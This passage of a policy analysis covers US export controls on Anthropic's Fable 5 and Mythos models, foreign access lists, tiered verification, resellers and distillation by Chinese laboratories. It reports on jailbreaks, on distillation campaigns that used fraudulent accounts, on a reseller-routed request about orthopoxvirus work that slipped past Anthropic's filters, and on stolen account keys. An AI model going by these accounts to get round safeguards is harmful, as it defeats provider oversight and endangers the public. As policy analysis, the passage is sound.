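The law covers "technology", meaning information that someone needs to develop, produce or use some other item. A general-purpose model fits that definition much less easily than a drawing for a missile part does. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed to make or use. The department had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

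The government's best argument is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Suppose a foreign user asks for code that breaks into a hospital network, and the model supplies it. Export law already covers some software and equipment for cyberattacks, so information needed to develop or use them counts as technology. Rozenshtein thinks such an answer arguably qualifies, and it clearly goes abroad. But this theory wouldn't cover an analyst in Lyon who asks for a summary of a contract. It could justify a blanket ban only as a precaution, on the view that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do so.

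Lutnick's letter also has a textual problem. It controls the two models by name but does not mention their outputs, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

The government could make a second argument, based on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. If a foreign laboratory can extract some of a model's abilities by asking enough questions, then perhaps giving it access amounts to giving it the model. The Harvard essay counters this with a close parallel from software. Programmers write software as readable source code, and computers run it as object code, which people can barely read. With great effort, an engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule for foreigners inside the United States. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing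 object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

BIS's own record is the main evidence against the government. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that a customer who uses software over a network, without receiving the source code or underlying technology, has not received an export. Companies have built cloud businesses on those opinions, which are still on BIS's website. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Users of Fable 5 do not see its weights or source code.

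Opponents of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. They argue that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had power over remote use. This is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes vote for a bill to confirm a power they think an agency already has. An agency may also reinterpret a regulation. But Lutnick appears to assume the power in his letter without explaining the change, and in November BIS avoided the issue by regulating rented computing through the movement of chips.

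The order had a much stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving a foreign national access to weights is probably a release of technology. These were also the people Anthropic most needed. Rozenshtein worried at the time that the order might shut out some of the researchers who could repair the safeguards, and the letter of 26 June exempted them.

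The Harvard essay also mentions a defence that seems weaker, which is that Fable 5 qualifies for the exemption for published software because hundreds of millions of people could use it. But Anthropic had distributed the model's answers and kept the software to itself. The company would struggle to argue both that users never received the model and that it had published the model to them.

The government could seek firmer authority in sanctions law. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to forbid American companies to supply certain cloud services to Russia. That statute covers services more clearly than export law does, but it protects the free flow of "informational materials", such as books and films, and a developer could argue that these include a model's answers. It also has no ready equivalent of the is-informed letter. Neither statute therefore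 gives the executive branch a secure basis for restricting ordinary remote use of a model, and the sound course would be for Congress to pass a law.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but Legion LegalTech, an American firm that makes software for lawyers, asked the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June to strike down the order (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*), The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada.

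Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and told the court that losing it threatened the firm's survival. It mainly argues that no statute gives Lutnick the power he used. Legion relies partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion also invokes the protection for informational materials, but this helps only if the government relies on sanctions law instead, because the statute Lutnick cited contains no such protection.

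The court does not appear to have ruled. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can now argue that the case is moot. Legion can answer that he withdrew only the controls, still claims the power to impose them, and could send another letter at any time. Until a court rules on whether BIS has that power, the agency can threaten to use it.

### The voluntary framework

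Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a step. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a system for reviewing models with advanced cyber abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop classified tests with other agencies, and its director would decide which models were "covered frontier models".

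Developers could then voluntarily ask whether an unfinished model would be covered, let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners. These organisations would receive the model early, mainly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the text, the 30 days run up to the model's release to the other trusted partners, not to its public release as news accounts often say, so the public may wait considerably longer.

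BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The final text also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. As early as 8 June, Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) warned that the order depended on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

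In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the result amounts to licensing. He relies heavily on the case of OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a general release. Conner argues that OpenAI's consent was not quite free, because it had just seen what happened to a company that displeased the government.

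A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases, but two other people told the same reporters that officials were deciding who could use new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step.

Kessler's testimony makes the official denial hard to accept. When a congressman asked what would compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the route in the executive order. The companies are in much the same position as licence applicants, but worse off in one respect, because a licence normally protects its holder. Anthropic had reportedly tested Fable 5 with the government and obtained its approval, but still received the letter three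 days after release.

The framework is secret, and Fortune reported in August that the administration does not plan to publish it. Officials finished it on time and presented it to a handful of companies, which agreed to it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the executive order requires secrecy only for the tests and the threshold. Reports suggest that the framework covers only leading-edge closed models that pose national security risks. If so, a developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, even though that is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

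Most of what else the public knows comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued about three weeks later (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House that month to publish the framework.

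On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, identifying the partners that officials had cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials took these names from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted. The government cited only one document as the framework's legal authority, a draft executive order from May.

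The list shows that officials were clearing individual customers by name, and had begun before the framework existed, which supports the critics on an important point. The list does not show whether a developer has ever refused to follow it, or what happened if one did. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that outsiders still cannot tell whether the framework stops a developer from sharing a covered model with a foreign government.

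### Tests for a sound order

Anthropic and most critics of the June order accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a model quickly. They object to how Lutnick did it, and their proposals amount to four requirements: published criteria, proportionality, notice and appeal.

The government should publish its criteria so that companies know beforehand what would trigger an order and what would end it. The questions in the House members' letter of 18 June are a good checklist: whether other models on the market have the same ability, what standard the department would use to lift the restriction, and who would decide. Officials can fairly keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn what worries the government. Those reasons don't justify withholding the kind of harm, the level of risk or the name of the person in charge.

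The government could take its criteria from several places. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a temporary entry on its control list, in a category called 0Y521, so that all developers know which technical features matter. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they take to use, and how easy they are to find. The scale is sensible, but the government would be using it to judge the companies that wrote it.

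**Proportion.** The remedy should match the fault. In June the government used one measure for everything, and Rasser proposes a ladder instead.

| What reviewers find | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more logging |
| A dangerous ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory fixes |
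| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Under the ladder, the June jailbreak would call for a patch if Anthropic's account is right and an emergency order if Sacks's is. The ladder therefore depends on an independent judge of the facts, and Rasser would create a new agency for this, built on CAISI. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. By one estimate, it needs $84 million a year. Some safety researchers consider it too exposed to politics because the commerce secretary can dismiss its head at any time. Rasser agrees, and would give the new agency protected funding and its leaders fixed terms.

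Anthropic received a letter with no details of the alleged risk and no time to respond. Under Rasser's plan, the agency would take up to 72 hours to check a specific claim before imposing a temporary measure, and would have to publish a written finding within 30 days. The agency would be checking one reported fault in a model it had already examined before release. That is a far smaller job than assessing a whole frontier model, which sceptics doubt anyone can do in three days.

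A warning does give hostile users some time. This is a serious problem with chips, because a buyer who hears of a coming ban can stockpile them. A user of a closed model can't stockpile it and can only ask it more questions over those three days, and the maker can watch for that and block the riskiest requests. No notice period would make sense if someone were stealing the model's weights.

Rasser and Conner both want judges to be able to review any order, and Conner would consider letting Congress overturn one. Customers need the right to seek review as well as developers, because a developer with other models to release has good reason to settle quietly. A small firm like Legion, though, may not survive the wait. An ordinary lawsuit is too slow for either, since the June order ended a week after Legion filed. Rasser would therefore put the burden on the government by having a restriction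 lapse automatically if officials missed a deadline for proving their case.

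## Deciding who abroad may use a restricted model

Few governments want to bar all foreigners from using a model, so someone has to decide which ones may use it. The decision can depend on each user's nationality or location, on the customer's home country or owners, or on a list of approved organisations. Anthropic has applied or been subject to most of these criteria since September 2025.

Suppose the bank in Lyon has offices in a dozen countries. Its 60 security staff work in four of them: 30 in Lyon, 15 in New York, 10 in Singapore and 5 in Shanghai. Twelve of the New York staff and two of the Lyon staff are American citizens or permanent residents. The bank also owns 49 per cent of a payments company in Singapore, and a Chinese bank owns the other 51 per cent.

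### Nationality

To apply a nationality rule, a provider must see every user's passport or residence permit. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June order, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

Checking passports is not enough to control who uses a restricted model, because a business often has one account for many employees, and some requests come from programs that run unattended. The provider has to trust the business to check which of its employees are allowed to use the model.

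If nationality were the only test, 14 of the bank's 60 people could use the model. The June order would have allowed only 12, because it also required a licence to export the model to any country, and two of the 14 are in France. Three people in New York would lose access to the model while colleagues in the same office kept it. Those colleagues might also need legal advice on whether they could email the model's findings to Lyon.

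Most of the people this rule shuts out are employed to fix the bank's software, but it lets in an American who works for a Chinese state company. Nationality is a poor guide to someone's employer, and it is probably the most expensive of these facts to check.

### Location and home country

A location rule takes much less work to apply, because the provider checks the internet address and billing country, which it already has. The bank's five people in Shanghai lose access to the model and the other 55 keep it. But if the bank routes all its traffic through Lyon, the Shanghai staff will appear to be in France.

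The rule also misses foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic had long barred use from China, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that Chinese companies continued to access its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

A government can instead sort customers by home country, as the AI Diffusion Rule did with its three tiers. France was in the top tier, so the bank would have been treated favourably. The provider can check a customer's home country with little more than a company registration. But a customer based in an allied country may still have close links to China. American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Sorting by country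 also means that a hospital in a middle-tier country loses a tool for reasons unconnected with anything the hospital has done. The government also has to rank friendly countries in public, and they reacted badly to the 2025 tiers.

### Ownership

In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations anywhere in the world from using its models if their owners control them from places where it doesn't sell, such as China. The ban includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such places. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, and that staff in a foreign subsidiary can't easily resist. It also feared that such customers would use its models to improve their own.

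The provider must now trace shareholders. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Berlin. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company only 36 per cent of the Berlin firm, but it can choose the management of both companies. Anthropic's wording probably covers the Berlin firm, because control is the general test and the 50 per cent threshold is one instance of it. To apply that test, the provider first has to find out who owns the Dubai company.

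The bank passes, although the separate location rule still excludes its Shanghai office. The payments company in Singapore fails, even though it may run much of the same software as the bank and a flaw there could give an attacker a way into the bank's systems.

Ownership is a better test than nationality for concerns about rival states, because a government can put pressure on a subsidiary through its parent. A majority-ownership test would still miss pressure applied through a 40 per cent shareholder, a lender or a founder's family. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue from Anthropic's ownership rule in the hundreds of millions, and described Anthropic as the first major American AI company to announce such a ban.

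### Approved lists

With a list, the provider only has to check that an account belongs to a listed organisation. Whoever writes the list has the harder job of deciding which organisations to include.

Anthropic wrote its first access list for Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. JPMorgan was the only bank at first, according to S&P Global. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY Mellon followed, but banks in the eurozone still had no access on 8 May. The Lyon bank's 60 security staff would all have been without the model while their competitors in New York used it.

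Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying for two months for a place on the short list of approved users. Despite the list being short, a few unauthorised people from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

The letter of 26 June avoided the nationality problem by covering the foreign employees of every American organisation on its list. If the Lyon bank's New York subsidiary had been on that list, all 15 people there could have used the model. The 30 in Lyon would still have had no access, because they work for the parent company.

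Something similar happened in London. Harriet Rees, an adviser to the finance ministry, told Seers that very few banks in Britain had access to Mythos in July, and that they were mainly the British arms of American lenders (*UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). Limiting access to a list of organisations therefore brings back the nationality test, applied to companies.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a list of partners for less than two weeks. The risk consultancy RANE reports that the company said at the time that this kind of government vetting should not become the normal way to release models. OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, on its own initiative, according to RUSI. A short delay does most customers little harm, but outsiders did not know in June that this one would be short.

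### Access by application

Since October 2026, Anthropic has let security teams apply for a place instead of waiting for an invitation. Mythos 5.2, released in November, is available to them on the same basis, and life scientists have a separate programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules for security teams. The programme has three tiers, and each removes more of the safeguards against cyber misuse than the one before.

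| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

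The bank would apply for Defense Access with its registration number, a description of its security work and a promise that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys every week. If Anthropic's regional ban still applies, only the 55 people outside Shanghai could then use the model.

Staff who carry out practice attacks on the bank would need Red Team Access. To get it, the bank must show evidence of its security programme and its testers' skill, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and run background checks. If more people join than the limit allows, the whole organisation loses its special access until the number is back under the limit. Outside testers must submit their own applications.

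These checks cover what an organisation does and how well it guards the model, which bear much more directly on the risk of misuse than nationality does. But they may reject a skilled team that has no certificates or published work. They also take the applicant's word for some security controls, and they can't rule out theft by an employee of a certified company.

The model costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent in and $40 per million generated, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A bank may be more concerned about the monitoring than the price, because Anthropic by default keeps customers' data from Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse, and that data may include an account of every weakness in the bank's systems.

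RUSI asks who sets such tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse a rejected applicant has. Anthropic now publishes the criteria, at least for the lower tiers. Recourse is limited. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Some customers don't need the model itself. Since August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest fixes, but they can't give it instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because a user who receives only a patch can't steer the model towards an attack. The bank in Lyon could check its payment software this way without joining any list. The weak point is that a customer may not own the code it submits,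 and a description of a flaw is also useful to someone who has stolen the program.

### Who got in, and who decided

Anthropic chose the April group itself, though it was already discussing the model with American officials. By the end of that month the White House was opposing its plan to add about 70 organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this opposition to the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many without slowing the government's work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint."

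On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. Anthropic did not publish the organisations' names, but the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* identified some of them, including Samsung, the payments network Swift and NATO. The countries included France, Germany, India and South Korea, as well as Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States and Britain in the Five Eyes alliance.

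Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, assessed Mythos in April and was for some time the only known user outside the United States. Anthropic planned to give British banks access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026), but in May they were still waiting. The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic was willing but access was "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", as iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reported. After the June order, White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban as AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

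Japan negotiated access to Mythos Preview with the US Treasury. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in May, and he promised access in about two weeks, though it took three. According to the transcript of the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), Japan's government and some of its banks had the model by then. Katayama would not name the banks. She described Anthropic as a private company "at least in principle" and said the American government was taking a leading role.

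The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longest. Anthropic offered it access in late May, but the two sides had to settle the terms, including how much access the company would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that the agency had spent weeks petitioning a private American company to let it examine a threat to Europe's own infrastructure. The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5. By then the agency had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

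In June, the Financial Times named ENISA as one of the recipients. The names reported that month therefore show whom Anthropic had accepted, but some of those recipients may not have been using the model yet.

| Organisation | Mythos access | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview in April; no Mythos 5.1 by September | Safety and security testing |
| Banks in Britain | Very few by July, mainly arms of American banks | Unpublished |
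| Japan's government and some banks | Mythos Preview by 2 June | Agreed with the US Treasury; no payment by the Japanese state |
| Organisations in Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Part of the June expansion | Must first meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| NATO, Swift and Euroclear | Part of the June expansion | Must first meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 by 10 September, without 5.1 | Defensive use only |

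Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported the gaps at ENISA and the British institute. Those gaps may have closed since. Anthropic said in October that members of Project Glasswing would move to Specialized Access, which includes the newer versions.

For most of 2026, Anthropic proposed names and the US government could delay or block them, although the government had formal legal power over the list only during the 18 days of the June order. Anthropic now appears to decide alone who gets access to the two lower tiers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the government, so a foreign power-grid operator that wants the strongest version still effectively needs the government's approval.

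### Patching first

Supporters of a narrow list argue that defenders need a head start. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), accepted that the industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic reported that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

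A short list of approved users can protect many people who aren't on it. Mythos found a way to take over machines that run Linux, which most of the world's servers use. Once Linux's maintainers had fixed the flaws, the bank in Lyon could install the update without having access to Mythos. Adding thousands of users to scan the same code might even have slowed the fixes, because Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking reports and getting fixes installed. The 10,000 figure is the number of flaws found, many of which may still be unfixed.

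But nobody at Apple or the Linux Foundation will check the bank's own payment software. Katayama made a related point about Japanese banks, which depend unusually heavily on systems kept on their own premises. Organisations on the access list won't fix this kind of code for those left off it, which will face the same attackers once the attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos at the time, or at most one for every thousand in that estimate.

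The head start is also short. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By the June expansion, OpenAI had already given a larger group of trusted partners access to GPT-5.5, which has similar abilities.

A closed list is easiest to justify in the first weeks, while the maintainers of widely shared software use the model. After that, the case for letting other defenders apply, or at least have their code scanned, becomes much stronger. Anthropic took six months to open applications for Mythos.

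The head start doesn't explain why the first list was so American. Anthropic chose the June group by whether an attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic, which for most partners meant affecting more than 100 million people. Swift and Samsung would surely have met that standard in April. Anthropic may have found American partners quicker to vet, but the White House's resistance to a larger list probably also delayed access for foreign defenders.

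## Keeping excluded users out: resellers, distillation and theft

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers there run a thriving market in access to it. Access restrictions can also fail when a rival developer distils the restricted model, or when someone steals a customer's login or the model's weights. There is plentiful evidence of resale and distillation, but very little evidence that anyone in China gained access to Mythos.

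### Resellers

A reseller passes a customer's question to an American model through an account that appears to belong to someone eligible, then sends back the answer. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described this trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) draws on that work and lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among the buyers. Some pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, so a programmer in Shanghai, whom the restriction is meant to exclude, may pay far less for Claude than a bank in Lyon that pays full price.

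Resellers can charge so little partly because they cheat. Some sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. Others charge for a frontier model but send the question to a weaker one, so some of the apparent leakage of frontier models is really access to weaker ones. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that a model bought through resellers scored 37 per cent on one medical test, against about 84 per cent for the genuine version.

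China's Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-espionage, warned about these services on 8 June 2026. Its notice, which Sinocism has translated, calls them "AI transfer stations" and acknowledges their attractions, including low prices, local payment methods and a way round foreign restrictions. The ministry warned that some store users' data without adequate encryption, sell it, or install backdoors on developers' computers, as The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* reported. It advised developers to choose authorised platforms but did not tell them to give up American models. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) took the notice as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from AI developers to middlemen. Beijing and Washington both have reasons to dislike this market, but Chinese companies also benefit from it.

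Resale defeats most tests a provider might apply to its customers, because the provider sees only the reseller's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a complete grant application for work on live orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, at a laboratory with state links. The proposed research was meant to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's filters let the application through. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity by institutions tied to adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

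### How distillation works

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers a large set of questions. The developer keeps the good answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an example that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

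A developer can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's work, as well as to supply answers. The student tries a task many times, the teacher scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which providers often hide or summarise. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic measured the difference this makes by testing student models on repairing faults in real software. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the tasks, and one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent. Hiding the reasoning clearly helps, but a student model trained without it can still learn to program capably.

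Distillation can't reproduce everything the teacher model does, and the student model still needs chips to train and run. The Shanghai researchers cautioned that developers who rely too much on distillation may come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over either, because some are separate filters that stay on the provider's servers, and a distiller has little reason to collect refusals.

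Distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even if the distiller never asks about them. In Anthropic's experiments, better general reasoning helped a student model towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, although the conversations it was trained on contained little about either subject. If that holds more widely, providers that block only questions about hacking and pathogens will leave much of the risk in place.

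### The accusations of February 2026 and after

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. By September Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, and the largest was Alibaba's.

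| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers for Chinese users |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

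Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation by other firms. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

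The companies have said little in response. In September America's NSA, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused the same three firms, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. None of the six responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's embassy had called an April accusation by the White House "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments.

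Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's complaint is instead about false accounts and breach of its terms. Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute within a long argument over what separates fraud from standard practice, in which Anthropic has itself had to settle a copyright case.

Anthropic's more serious allegation is that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own customers' conversations into Claude and trained on the results. Some of those customers had come through services popular in the United States and Europe, and their conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. Someone who deliberately avoided Claude could therefore still have had their words sent to it.

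The exact counts come from Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls on China, and the American agencies may have relied partly on data from the same companies. But Reuters, in an investigation that AsiaOne carried, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers at Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan describing their use of OpenAI's models in this way. The documents leave no doubt that the practice exists, but they can't confirm a figure like 151 million.

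The importance of distillation is harder to judge. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because distillers need advanced chips too. They do need chips to train the student model, but the provider's chips compute the teacher model's answers, so distillation replaces some of the computing that the controls withhold.

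### Theft and the suspected access to Mythos

Outsiders have used American models without permission. Forum members gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and kept that access for two weeks, according to AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026). In another case, criminals broke into a software company, stole an account key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to the provider to come from a customer it has already approved.

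The claim about China is much weaker. Semafor reported on 13 June, the day after the export order, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The report relied on one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group it was, how it had got in, or how the White House had found out.

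Fortune (2026) summarised the same report differently, saying officials suspected the group of using the jailbreak that Amazon had found. The two accounts imply different failures, because anyone with an account could have tried a jailbreak on Fable 5, whereas an intruder could reach Mythos only by getting past Anthropic's list of approved organisations.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House did not raise Chinese access to Mythos in talks with the company about the jailbreak and the export controls. The suspicion could still be correct, since officials may have had intelligence they were unwilling to share. But Anthropic held the usage records, so asking it to search them would have been the quickest way to find an intruder. Lutnick's letter also cited only a risk of access, not an actual intrusion. In September Anthropic wrote that it had seen no attempts to distil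 Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which is mildly reassuring, although it may have missed some.

The distillers, the forum members and the criminals all worked through accounts, which a provider can close, and none of them needed the model weights.

### How well the defences work

In February Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the kinds that fraudsters abused most. Alibaba's campaign began two months later. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Identity checks make fraud more expensive, but on a service with millions of customers they don't stop a well-funded company. They should work better when access is limited to a short list of customers, because staff can examine each applicant. No distillation attempts on Mythos are known, which is consistent with this.

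Monitoring how customers use the model has produced better results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new measures cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. New customers can no longer edit the conversation history that Claude works from, and two classifiers block attempts to extract its reasoning. Users who keep trying face lower usage limits and must pay for the blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

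These early figures come from the company that built the defences and cover only the distillers it can detect. Even a 90 per cent cut would leave a campaign of Alibaba's size with about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three February campaigns together, and a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million.

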